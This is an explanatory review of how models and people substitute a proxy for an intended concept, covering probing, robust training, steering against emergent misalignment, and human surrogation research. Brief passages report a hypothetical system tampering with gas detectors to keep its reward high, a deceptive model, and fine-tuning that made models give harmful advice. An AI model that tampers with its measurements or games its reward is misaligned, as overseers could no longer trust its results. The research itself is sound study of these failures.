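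To measure interventions, Karlekar and colleagues push activations towards the opposite label and compare two continuations. One fits the original label, such as "is" after a singular subject, and the other fits the opposite label, such as "are". For example i, let ℓᵢ be the average log-probability per token of the original continuation minus that of the opposite one. The geometric mean likelihood ratio is

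GMLR = exp(average of ℓᵢ).

A lower GMLR is better, and a value below 1 means the model now favours the opposite continuation on average. If the original continuation is three times as likely as the opposite one in one example and one twelfth as likely in another, the GMLR is √(3 × 1/12) = 0.5.

They tested three concepts. For verb agreement, the concept was a plural subject and the environment was a simple or complex sentence. For refusal, the concept was a harmful request and the environment was a direct or adversarial prompt. In both cases, 95% of training examples followed the usual pairing of label and environment, but only 5% did in the reversed test. For toxicity, the environment was the group a statement was about. In training, 65% of statements were about LGBTQ people, and in the shifted tests 65% were about another group. Each cell below gives accuracy, then GMLR.

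| Concept and model | Test data | Difference in means | Logistic regression | CARE, shared | CARE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 | As in training | 93.3% / 1.68 | 93.2% / 19.2 | 99.4% / 7.00 | 99.7% / 1.90 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 | Reversed | 6.0% / 0.31 | 19.2% / 27.8 | 84.5% / 11.2 | 85.9% / 3.71 |
| Verb agreement, Ministral-3B | Reversed | 6.0% / 0.27 | 7.2% / 57.9 | 79.4% / 0.17 | 6.1% / 0.48 |
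| Refusal, Gemma-2B | As in training | 94.7% / 0.007 | 94.5% / 0.25 | 91.0% / 0.011 | 96.7% / 0.013 |
| Refusal, Gemma-2B | Reversed | 44.0% / 0.044 | 46.5% / 0.81 | 81.5% / 0.010 | 43.4% / 0.006 |
| Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B | Reversed | 24.0% / 3.45 | 33.6% / 7.45 | 44.5% / 9.10 | 42.0% / 2.45 |
| Toxicity, Ministral-3B | As in training | 78.3% / 0.61 | 78.4% / 0.81 | 87.2% / 0.62 | 79.8% / 0.56 |
| Toxicity, Ministral-3B | Other groups | 69.4% / 0.61 | 72.6% / 0.81 | 79.0% / 0.63 | 73.2% / 0.52 |

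The standard probes for verb agreement had mostly learned sentence complexity. After the shift, CARE's shared score was much more accurate than these probes, although it was still worse than guessing on Qwen2.5-7B. The GPT-2 and Qwen results come from one of the two layers tested in each model.

The combined score sometimes failed as badly as the standard probes. This is probably because 95% of the training examples within each environment had the same label, so a residual that only detected its own environment would have done well.

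One of the two CARE scores was significantly the most accurate in 28 of 30 test settings, and one of the two had the lowest GMLR in 19. These counts somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the better score varies and a user would have to choose one beforehand.

The best direction for measurement was often not the best for intervention. On the reversed GPT-2 test, the difference in means was right only 6% of the time but had the lowest GMLR. Pushing along a mixture of number and complexity still changes number, which may be enough to change the verb. Similarly, a refusal direction that Andy Arditi and colleagues selected for its effect on behaviour controlled Gemma-2B's refusals very well, with a GMLR of 0.009 on the reversed test, but was only 50% accurate at detecting harmful requests.

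The shared direction also transferred to new data. It was the most accurate method in 11 of 15 tests on groups absent from the toxicity training data. On 400 prompts from WildGuard, a separate safety dataset, it reached 79.7% with Gemma-2B, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. With Qwen2.5-7B, the advantage was only three or four points.

Karlekar and colleagues checked whether the residuals capture what they should by constructing artificial concepts and adding noise from real GPT-2 activations. They measured the *swap cost*, which is the accuracy with the correct residual minus the accuracy with the other environment's residual. When the concept had one direction everywhere, the swap cost was close to zero, and logistic regression and the best version of CARE both scored 99.7%. When the two environments had conflicting directions, the swap cost was large, and logistic regression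 scored 54.1% while the best version of CARE scored 96.4%. A simpler method that fitted the shared direction first and the residuals afterwards scored 92.8%.

It is less clear why the shared direction does so well on real data. In another test on verb agreement, Karlekar and colleagues randomly flipped half of the training environment labels, which made them uninformative. The shared score's accuracy on the reversed data fell only slightly with Ministral-3B, from 77.6% to 75.0%, and rose with GPT-2, from 83.5% to 88.0%. They interpret this as robustness to wrong labels, but it also means that, at least on this task, the advantage over logistic regression doesn't depend on knowing which environment each example came from.

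### Whether the target is there too

A model that uses a proxy may still represent the target. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the activations formed two main clusters according to Alice's opinion, but within each cluster the positive and negative reviews were visibly separate. Jayabahu's deceptive model also represented the true bit.

Researchers have retrained only the last layer of image classifiers to test whether a network that relies on a proxy also represents the intended concept. This layer is a linear classifier applied to the network's final activations, so retraining it is much like fitting a new probe. Suppose a network identifies birds by their backgrounds. Researchers retrain its last layer on a small dataset in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. If the network then recognises birds on unusual backgrounds, the earlier layers, which did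 not change, must already have contained information about the birds themselves.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) is the best-known statement of this finding. Its method, Deep Feature Reweighting, relies on the argument that ordinary training already teaches a network the intended features well enough. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert examined this argument and tried the method on realistic medical data. They found that it can improve worst-group accuracy, but that the retrained classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

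If the proxy kept the target from developing fully, as in gradient starvation, we would expect retraining the last layer to succeed only partly, because it can reweight features the network already has but can't create missing ones. Like worst-group accuracy, it also requires knowing the proxy.

### Concepts as an explanation of a model's answer

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people understand, such as "yellow belly", and then bases its final answer only on them. Post-hoc versions add this step to a trained network by fitting concept directions to its activations. If those directions track something other than the named concepts, the explanation they give for an answer is wrong, even if the answer is correct.

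A concept bottleneck model can be accurate even if its scores don't measure the concepts they are named after. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random directions and found that the models were nearly as accurate as those with meaningful concepts. If the activations vary in only m independent ways, m random scores are generally enough to reconstruct them, just as two equations determine two unknowns. The final classifier can then solve the task whatever the scores are supposed to mean.

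They therefore checked the concepts directly, using artificial images of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. When they learned the concepts from images that looked very different from the task images, concept accuracy was 98% on the images used for learning and 77% on the task images. The final classifier still identified every object correctly, but when they replaced it with the correct rule for combining the concepts, accuracy fell to 21%.

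A vision-language model can also label the concepts. As with human evaluators, random errors do less harm than predictable ones. Concept accuracy was still 98% when 25% of the labels were randomly wrong. But if the labelling model labels a boat as present whenever it detects water, the learned "boat" direction partly tracks water. Concept accuracy was 56% with labels from CLIP, a widely used vision-language model.

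For concepts learned from another dataset, Schmalwasser and colleagues give an upper limit on the error:

task error ≤ error on the other dataset + ½d + Ω + λ.

Here d measures how different the two sets of inputs are, Ω allows for limited data, and λ is the combined error on both datasets of the best single rule. They estimate d by training a classifier to tell the datasets apart. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, d is about 2(1 − 2ε). This estimate requires no concept labels from the task, and in their tests its correlation with the actual error was over 0.9.

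They treat λ as negligible because they assume that a concept means the same thing in both datasets and only the inputs change. This assumption fails if the annotators of the two datasets use different criteria. Suppose the datasets contain the same kinds of images, but 20% of the images would be labeled "striped" under one set of criteria and not under the other. Then d is zero, but directions that fit the first dataset perfectly are wrong on 20% of the second, and λ accounts for all of that error.

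A fixed meaning may not be enough either, because the bound covers only the rules that the concept projection can express. If a network encodes stripes on fabric along one direction and stripes on animals along another, a single direction may fit both badly even though "stripe" means the same thing in each case. The classifier that estimates d distinguishes fabric from animals but can't detect whether the direction for stripes has changed.

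## Training methods that separate a concept from its neighbours

If the target and a proxy fit the training data equally well, more data of the same kind will not separate them, so developers have to add other information. They can include examples where the target and proxy disagree, record which environment each example came from, have a person choose between candidate rules, or identify a direction in the activations that the model should not learn to use.

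### Searching for conflict cases

The most direct remedy is to train on more conflict cases, where the concept and its proxy disagree, but these may be hard to find in a large space of situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues search for them using regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret in mazes where the cheese is there and high regret in most others. Searching for high regret can therefore find conflict cases without anyone having to identify the proxy.

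Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax expected regret instead assumes an adversary that responds to each policy π with the distribution of levels Λ on which π has the most regret. The aim is to find the policy with the smallest worst case:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ).

Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of this minimum also comes within ε of the best possible average return in deployment. This holds for any mix of levels that the adversary could have chosen. The proof has three steps:

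1. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level. That policy has no regret anywhere, so the minimum is zero.
2. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε, even on the worst distribution for it.
3. The deployment distribution cannot be worse than the worst one, so the policy's regret there is also at most ε.

In the earlier numerical example, a proxy-following policy passed ordinary training with a tolerance of 0.02 and then earned less than 0.55 in deployment. With the same tolerance, every policy that passes the minimax test earns at least 0.98. This guarantee does not depend on α, the share of conflict cases in training, because the adversary can put all its weight on any level, however rare.

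An adversary that maximises regret is more useful than one that minimises return, because the latter could choose mazes where walls surround the cheese. No policy can get any return in those mazes, so the mouse can't learn anything from them.

### Regret-based training in the mazes

No real adversary can check every level, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical approximations. Prioritized level replay samples levels, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. ACCEL does the same, but also makes small random edits to levels and keeps the edited versions that produce high regret. They compared both methods with domain randomization, which trains on levels drawn from a fixed mix.

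Each regret-based method was paired with two ways of estimating regret. One used a graph algorithm to calculate the best possible return exactly, which is feasible only in simple games. The other used the highest return the agent had achieved so far in each level.

The researchers used three games: the corner maze, a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of conflict levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on conflict levels.

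With domain randomization, agents followed the proxy in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of training levels were conflict cases. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this. Every regret-based method succeeded in the corner maze with 1% conflict cases. ACCEL with exact regret performed well in all three games whenever training included any conflict cases, though regret-based training took about twice as long.

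The other combinations failed once conflict levels became rare enough. When their share was zero, replay had no conflict levels to find. ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its edits could create conflict levels, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

ACCEL also did worse than domain randomization in keys and chests when it used the agent's own best return to estimate regret. The conflict levels in that game have few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return in them by chance. Its regret in those levels therefore looks small, and the adversary passes over them.

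The method also depends on a correct reward in the conflict levels. Suppose a faulty sensor rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner in exactly the mazes where the cheese was elsewhere. A mouse that went to the cheese would have high regret, and the adversary would keep choosing these mazes until the mouse stopped going to the cheese in them.

### Editing pictures into conflict cases

Developers can produce conflict cases for image classifiers by editing pictures. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting classifiers that had learned a proxy. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters a picture just enough to change the classifier's answer and then has an expert judge whether the subject of the picture has really changed.

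For example, a classifier meant to detect smiles may change its answer when an edit to a picture changes only a watermark in the corner. The edited picture then goes into the training data with its original label, which adds a conflict case without anyone having to suspect the watermark beforehand. The method can work even when the original data contains no conflict cases.

The method gave the best accuracy averaged over groups in six of nine tests. However, the tests used a model trained on balanced data in place of the human expert, and its judgements were probably better than many developers could obtain. If the expert makes the same mistake as the classifier, the method treats the picture as showing a genuine change and discards it, so the classifier continues to rely on the proxy.

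### Using differences between environments

Developers who cannot identify conflict cases may still know which environment each example came from. They can use this information to identify the proxy if it predicts the label better in some environments than in others while the target predicts it equally well in all of them.

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization in 2019 to make use of this. As *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes it, the method looks for a representation of the input for which one classifier is the best choice in every training environment at once. The practical version, which *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) uses as a baseline, fixes the final classifier at w = 1 and penalises the representation Φ if another value of w would suit an environment better:

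sum over environments e of R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖², with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here R_e is the loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the complaint sorter is trained on complaints from two offices. In the first, 90% of long complaints and 10% of short ones are urgent. In the second, the figures are 60% and 40%. A model that relies on length should give a long complaint log-odds of log 9 (about 2.2) in the first office but log 1.5 (about 0.4) in the second. If it uses log 3 (about 1.1) for both, the two gradients are about −0.16 and 0.16, so the model incurs a penalty. A model that relies on wording incurs no penalty if wording indicates urgency equally well in both offices. But if length were 90% reliable in both offices, a model that relied on length would also incur no penalty.

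Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove a general version of this last point for a simplified linear model. If the proxy is related to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data can identify the target. Otherwise, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number that belong to the target, E is the number of environments, and γ measures how much the proxy features differ between environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, while doubling γ divides it by four. A few very different environments can therefore be worth more than many similar ones, provided that their differences expose every proxy feature.

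Finding the target may take too much computation even when there is enough data to identify it. Zhou and colleagues also show that, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume, an exhaustive search would find the target in some cases where no efficient algorithm can.

Worst-group training requires more detailed labels. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, divides examples by both label and proxy, so that short urgent complaints form one group and long urgent ones another. It then minimises the loss in the worst group:

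min over models f of max over groups g of average loss of f in g.

In practice, it gives more weight to groups whose losses have been high. Developers must know the proxy and record its value for every training and validation example. They must also limit overfitting, because a large network can memorise a few cases where the concept and proxy conflict and keep using the proxy for everything else.

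Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on three image datasets. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy under low, then high, diversity between environments.

| Task and proxy | Ordinary training | Invariance penalty | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour | 54% / 76% | 61% / 84% | not reported |
| Hair colour, gender | 76% / 89% | 82% / 90% | 85% / 91% |
| Bird type, background | 68% / 84% | 74% / 86% | 79% / 87% |

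On the hair and bird datasets, "high diversity" meant data without the strong shared bias, so the proxy was much less useful. Using this data raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 13 points on hair and 16 on birds, while switching to Group DRO on the biased data raised it by only 9 and 11. On the digits, the invariance penalty improved accuracy by 7 points even when the environments did not differ, so that improvement must come from something other than differences between environments.

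Delzer and Bender's tests were harder. Four of them used 800 training images, with only eight conflict cases in each class, and applied Group DRO to correct a classifier that had already learned the proxy. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3% when the proxy was background brightness, and from 9.2% to 53.9% when it was a colour cast that varied between hospitals. It hardly changed accuracy for hair colour (38.2% to 39.4%) and slightly lowered it for smiles (7.3% to 4.8%). The validation data held only two images from each minority group, so the choice of settings depended partly on luck.

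These results also relied on correct group labels. In another test on the hospital images, Group DRO reached 75.6% with correct labels but 38.6% with labels from an automatic tool, below the uncorrected model's 42.1%. For four of the nine datasets, the tool's labels were too poor to use.

Other evaluations are also mixed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites work by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which well-tuned ordinary training outperformed many specialised methods on image benchmarks. Some methods try to make a network's representations of different environments similar. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that these methods often match backgrounds or colours instead of the objects, and that some baselines did worse than ordinary training.

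Methods that train without group labels may still need them for model selection. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every model it compares, including those trained without group labels.

If the data contains no conflict cases, some groups are empty and Group DRO has nothing to reweight. If the conflict cases are mislabelled, Group DRO may do harm, because a model that follows the target will have a high loss on them and training will give them more weight.

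### Learning several rules and choosing one

Another approach is to learn several rules that fit the training data and decide between them afterwards. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output heads, each of which is a separate classifier. All the heads must fit the labelled data, but they must also give statistically independent answers on unlabelled data from the new setting. The loss is

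Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(fᵢ).

L is the ordinary loss on labelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. D discourages a head from giving nearly every new case the same answer.

Suppose a new batch contains 25 complaints of each kind: long and urgent, long and routine, short and urgent, short and routine. A head that classifies by length and a head that classifies by urgency agree on exactly half of them, so their mutual information is zero. It would be log 2, or about 0.69, if they always agreed or always disagreed. The method therefore does not simply reward disagreement, since a head that always gave the opposite of the length-based answer would still be using length.

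A person then labels the cases on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels. In one test, every water bird in the labelled training data was on water and every land bird was on land. The chosen head had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately. Choosing between the separate networks with the same kind of labels gave only 36.0%, so the improvement came from making the heads differ.

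The method also worked on the pictures that pair a digit with a car or truck, where ordinary networks rely entirely on the digit. It exceeded 75% accuracy when the pairing no longer held, while the other methods did no better than guessing. It did less well on hair colour, reaching 55.0%. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, reached 81.1% when its developers tuned it with group labels but only 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy.

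The developers don't need to know what the proxy is, but they need unlabelled cases from the new setting where the target and proxy disagree, and someone who can label a few of them correctly. If the target and proxy agree on all the new data, heads that follow them give identical answers, and forcing the answers apart can only introduce mistakes. With two heads, neither might follow the target. If the labeller makes the same mistakes as the proxy, they will choose the wrong head.

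Armstrong's concept extrapolation applies the same idea to goals. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a system that learns its reward from pictures of smiling faces marked "happy" and unsmiling faces marked "sad". When it is shown smiling faces marked "sad", it should produce several candidate rewards, such as one that follows the expression and one that follows the text. Which to pursue depends on what people want.

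Unlabelled data helps by limiting the number of candidate features. In Armstrong's example, each picture shows two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit is also enough to classify the picture. If new unlabelled pictures show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful candidates are different.

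Armstrong also believes that, for a capable system trained on videos of happy people, "make people happy" would be a fairly simple extension of its reward, though "make videos of happy people" would fit the data better. He says he has not proved this, and that whether concepts extend safely is more a question for experiment than theory.

Armstrong and Gorman give an example in which the reward becomes wrong. A system is rewarded for lowering the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere, as measured by detectors around the world. If it tampers with the detectors, the reward stays high while the gas remains. More data from the detectors would not help, because the system has to learn that people care about the gas rather than the readings.

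### Asking an expert

An agent could also wait to ask for help until it meets a conflict case. Tu Trinh and colleagues tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using the CoinRun agent that had only seen coins at the far right. This agent could ask an expert, a second agent trained with coins in random places, to choose its next move.

The researchers first had the agent ask for help when it was uncertain about its next move. This improved its results, but it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin. They then used an anomaly detector on either the screen or the agent's activations to trigger the requests, which worked better. But asking at random moments did about as well as the anomaly detectors and significantly better than relying on the agent's uncertainty.

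To see how much the timing of help requests could improve, they trained a separate policy on the test levels to decide when to ask. Given the screen as input, this policy asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was in view and never otherwise. Given only the agent's activations, it asked less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's activations do not represent the coin at all, though this may be too strong, since Langosco and colleagues found that the coin slightly influenced agents trained in the same way. Still, an agent that barely represents a feature is unlikely to detect that the feature is in the wrong place.

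An agent that can ask an expert for help doesn't need training examples in which the concept and its proxy conflict, but the expert must know the right answer and be available before the agent does any harm.

### Changing activations during fine-tuning

Sometimes developers know which concept they want a model to avoid but have no data that separates it from the target. Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning for this situation in 2025. It removes an unwanted direction v, scaled to length 1, from the activations h during fine-tuning:

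h′ = h − (v·h)v.

When a direction is removed during training, the model cannot use it to reduce its loss, so it has to fit the data in some other way. But the removal may also stop the model from learning the target, as it did in Nadaf's experiment on bad advice.

This can happen whenever the target and proxy directions overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, removing the proxy direction shortens the target direction to 80% of its length, and if they are identical, it removes the target direction entirely. A model may also encode the proxy along different directions in different environments, a possibility that Karlekar and colleagues' probe allows for. Removing one direction then leaves the others in place.

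Delzer and Bender tested a related method on image classifiers, which keeps the projection in the network during fine-tuning. The method improved average accuracy over groups in all nine tests. It raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 62.6% in the test with the hospital colour cast, but made almost no difference for hair colour (38.2% to 38.8%).

Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction only during fine-tuning. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, training needs to change the weights less to produce it. The reasoning is the same as for inoculation prompts.

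In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested adding an "evil" direction during fine-tuning on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. This reduced broad misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by 96.6% on average. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it gave bad legal advice only 3.9% of the time, compared with 22.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

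The method failed in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. Training with the evil direction added left accuracy at 66%, or lowered it to 38% when the direction was added at a higher strength. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, so steering that makes those answers worse leaves it with fewer good ones to learn from.

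Kaczér and colleagues had more success with added data. They compared how well a normal model and several deliberately misaligned models predicted ordinary helpful answers, and selected the answers that the misaligned models predicted worst relative to the normal model. In effect, these are conflict cases for "harm the user". Adding these answers at a rate of 5% reduced broad misalignment by 94.3%, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour in all four areas. Because the misaligned models had been trained on other kinds of bad data, the developers did not need to know exactly what was wrong with the new data, but they did need to know what broad misalignment looks like and have correct answers that contradict it.

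Steering can also have unintended effects on other behaviour. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on made-up facts while adding a direction for hallucination. At the highest steering strength, Llama-3.1-8B still hallucinated in 94.6% of its answers, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 61% to 22%. In the same model, a direction for sycophancy reduced sycophancy much more, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in either case, so they did not reveal the change in refusals.

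## How people replace one concept with another

People also replace one concept with a nearby one without noticing, and researchers have studied at least three ways this happens. In attribute substitution, a person who is asked a hard question answers an easier one instead. In surrogation, a manager with a broad goal comes to treat a measure of that goal as the goal itself. In prevalence-induced concept change, a person keeps answering the same question but moves the line between "yes" and "no". Attribute substitution can happen within a single judgement, while surrogation affects a series of decisions. Neither requires the boundary of a category to move.

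### Answering an easier question

A mountain looks farther away in fog than on a clear day. People judge distance partly by blur, which serves as a proxy because distant mountains usually look blurred. Fog is a distribution shift because it adds blur without adding distance. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used this example in 1974 to explain how heuristics, or rules of thumb, lead to predictable errors.

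Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed that many heuristics share one process, attribute substitution. A person who has to judge a *target attribute*, such as the probability of an event, instead gives the value of a related *heuristic attribute* that comes to mind more readily. For example, jurors setting punitive damages may convert their outrage into a sum of money.

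People substitute one attribute for another only when three conditions hold. The target attribute must be hard to evaluate, which rules out questions with a readily remembered answer, such as one's own birthday. A related attribute must come to mind easily, either because people evaluate it automatically, as they do with resemblance, or because something has just drawn attention to it. Finally, the person must either miss the switch or leave it uncorrected.

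In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2002) described a 1973 experiment as a particularly strict test. It used a sketch of a fictional graduate student, Tom W., who was intelligent and orderly, made corny puns and had little sympathy for other people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. The experimenters wrote the sketch so that Tom resembled students in the smaller fields, and the correlation between the rankings by resemblance and by estimated size was −0.65.

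A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They also learned that the sketch dated from Tom's time in high school and relied on tests of doubtful validity. Such a sketch is weak evidence, so the best guess is one of the larger fields. The ranking by likelihood should therefore have correlated negatively with the ranking by resemblance, but the correlation was 0.97.

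This is a correlation between group averages, which can hide differences between individuals. Kahneman points out that the averages were widely spread, which means people mostly agreed. If they had disagreed, the average ranks of all nine fields would have been close to the middle.

A similar experiment described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. One group ranked eight descriptions of her present life by how closely she resembled them, and 85% put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Another group ranked the descriptions by probability, and 89% did the same. That order is reasonable for resemblance but impossible for probability, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

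One objection is that the participants understood "probable" differently from the experimenters and answered the question as they understood it. Kahneman grants that this may sometimes happen. For example, someone asked which basketball team will probably win could reasonably think the question is about which team is stronger. But Kahneman thinks it very unlikely that educated people's concept of probability is exactly the same as resemblance. In his view, they understand the question but answer a different one without noticing.

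In another experiment, students were asked how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between their answers was negligible when the happiness question came first, but 0.66 when the dating question came first. Kahneman argues that the dating question brings up students' feelings about their love lives, which they then use to answer the question about happiness.

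A correlation of 0.66 means the number of dates accounts for about 44% of the variation in reported happiness. Kahneman argues that the true link is stronger, because survey answers are imprecise and the number of dates only roughly reflects how a student feels about them. Even so, some students may have given their love life extra weight rather than judging their happiness by it alone.

### What makes people notice

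Anyone looking at a mountain can see whether the day is foggy and could allow for that when judging the distance, but most people don't. Similarly, the graduate students who ranked Tom's likely fields of study knew enough statistics to do better. Kahneman says such errors happen when fast, automatic thinking produces a wrong answer and slower, deliberate thinking fails to correct it. The substitute is relevant and comes to mind with high confidence, so people have little reason to check it.

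Reminders of the relevant rule help people avoid replacing one concept with another. People use statistical reasoning most often in problems about games of chance, less often in problems about sport and rarely in problems about someone's personality, even when the problems are formally identical. They pay more attention to how common each outcome is when an experimenter asks them to think like statisticians. When a version of the Linda problem offered only the two critical descriptions, people with statistical training made far fewer errors, but errors remained common among everyone else. Training alone did not help in the longer version, which listed the two descriptions among six others.

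Time pressure, a second task and even a good mood make people less likely to correct the substitution. Those who do notice a problem usually start from their first answer and adjust it too little.

Critics such as Gerd Gigerenzer have argued that if these errors disappear in suitable experiments, the idea of heuristics and biases is not very useful. Kahneman replies that the theory predicts the errors will disappear when a rule the person accepts comes to mind early enough. A more serious limitation is that the theory has no fixed list of heuristic attributes, so for almost any wrong answer, someone could name an easier question that the answer would fit. The Tom W. experiment avoids this problem because a separate group judged the suspected attribute, so the prediction could have failed.

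### Treating a measure as the goal

Companies often translate a strategy into numbers, for example by using a survey score to track customer satisfaction. Managers sometimes forget that such a number is only an imperfect stand-in and act as though it were what it measures. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this surrogation in *Lost in Translation* and explained it by attribute substitution, since a score is easier to think about than satisfaction. Unlike in the Tom W. problem, someone has deliberately supplied the substitute, and the manager sees it again at every decision.

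Choi and colleagues predicted that pay would affect surrogation by drawing managers' attention to whatever it rewards. A manager paid on one measure of a strategy can easily start treating that measure as the strategy itself, but when pay depends on several measures of the same strategy, no single one stands out. In two experiments, managers paid on a single measure surrogated more than those paid on several, as predicted.

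In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) compared performance pay with fixed pay. Akinyele recruited 80 participants online and asked them to imagine that they managed a city's water treatment plant and had to cut its costs. They chose among nine numbered treatment plans. All nine met the numerical standard for water quality, but a consultant had warned that they might still harm it. Half of the participants received a fixed payment worth $5, and half received 20% of the savings. Akinyele used the number of the chosen plan to measure surrogation, and it averaged 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with performance pay. Describing the city council as rigid or as flexible made no significant difference.

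The bonus in this experiment rewarded the same choices that counted as surrogation. A participant who understood that savings were not the whole aim could have chosen a high-numbered plan for the money, without any change in their concept of good water treatment. Choi and colleagues have better evidence against this explanation, because their participants still favoured the measure after the incentive was gone, and even when favouring it cost them money.

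Pay may not be necessary for surrogation. The abstract of a later paper, *Surrogation*, reports that the presence of a measure alone was enough to make managers surrogate, and that doing so takes less mental effort than keeping the strategy in mind. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* gives a possible reason. Phrases describing measures produced more activity than phrases describing strategies in brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones. This fits the idea that measures are easier to think about, though a difference in brain activity does not show that one concept has replaced another.

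Several changes reduce surrogation:

- **Choosing the strategy.** Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers surrogated less when they had helped to select the strategy. Taking part in the discussion without a say in the choice did not have the same effect.
- **Explaining decisions.** Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* describes an experiment by Jeremiah Bentley in which people who could explain their choices in words distorted their decisions less to suit the measure, and were less likely to take it for reality.
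- **Flexible measures.** In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), a flexible measurement system helped when the business environment was changing quickly and when choosing one investment meant giving up another.

The best-known example outside the laboratory is the American bank Wells Fargo, which had a strategy of selling more products to existing customers. According to the NZ Herald, its employees opened 3.5 million accounts without the customers' consent. Michael Harris and William Tayler, a co-author of the original experiments, see measurement as the real source of the bank's problems. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* instead attributes them to the targets, rewards and threats that the bank's leaders attached to the numbers.

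We cannot tell from this case whether surrogation occurred. An employee who opens a false account to meet a quota probably knows that it does nothing for the customer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target, whether or not anyone confuses the measure with the goal. A clearer example of surrogation would be an executive who saw the number of accounts rising and believed that the bank's relationships with its customers were improving.

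### When blue dots become rare

A person's concept can also change because examples of it become less common. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time for half a second each, and asked whether each dot was blue. The dots came in 100 shades, from very purple to very blue. For the first 200 trials, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range. This share then stayed the same for one group, but for the other it fell in steps to 40%, 28%, 16% and, from trial 351 onwards, 6%.

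The researchers analysed 21 participants and compared their first 200 answers with their last 200. People in the stable group were as likely to call a dot of a given shade "blue" at the end as at the beginning. People in the other group called more of the mid-range dots blue at the end, including some shades they had earlier called "not blue". Their answers for very purple and very blue dots hardly changed.

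No fact settles exactly where blue begins, so we compare the later answers with each person's own earlier ones. The later answers were not wrong in the way that the answers about Linda were. Participants also kept judging colour throughout instead of switching to an easier question, but they moved the boundary of what they called blue.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern with more complex concepts. In one experiment, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces looked threatening. As threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of the total, the students began to see threats in faces they had previously judged harmless.

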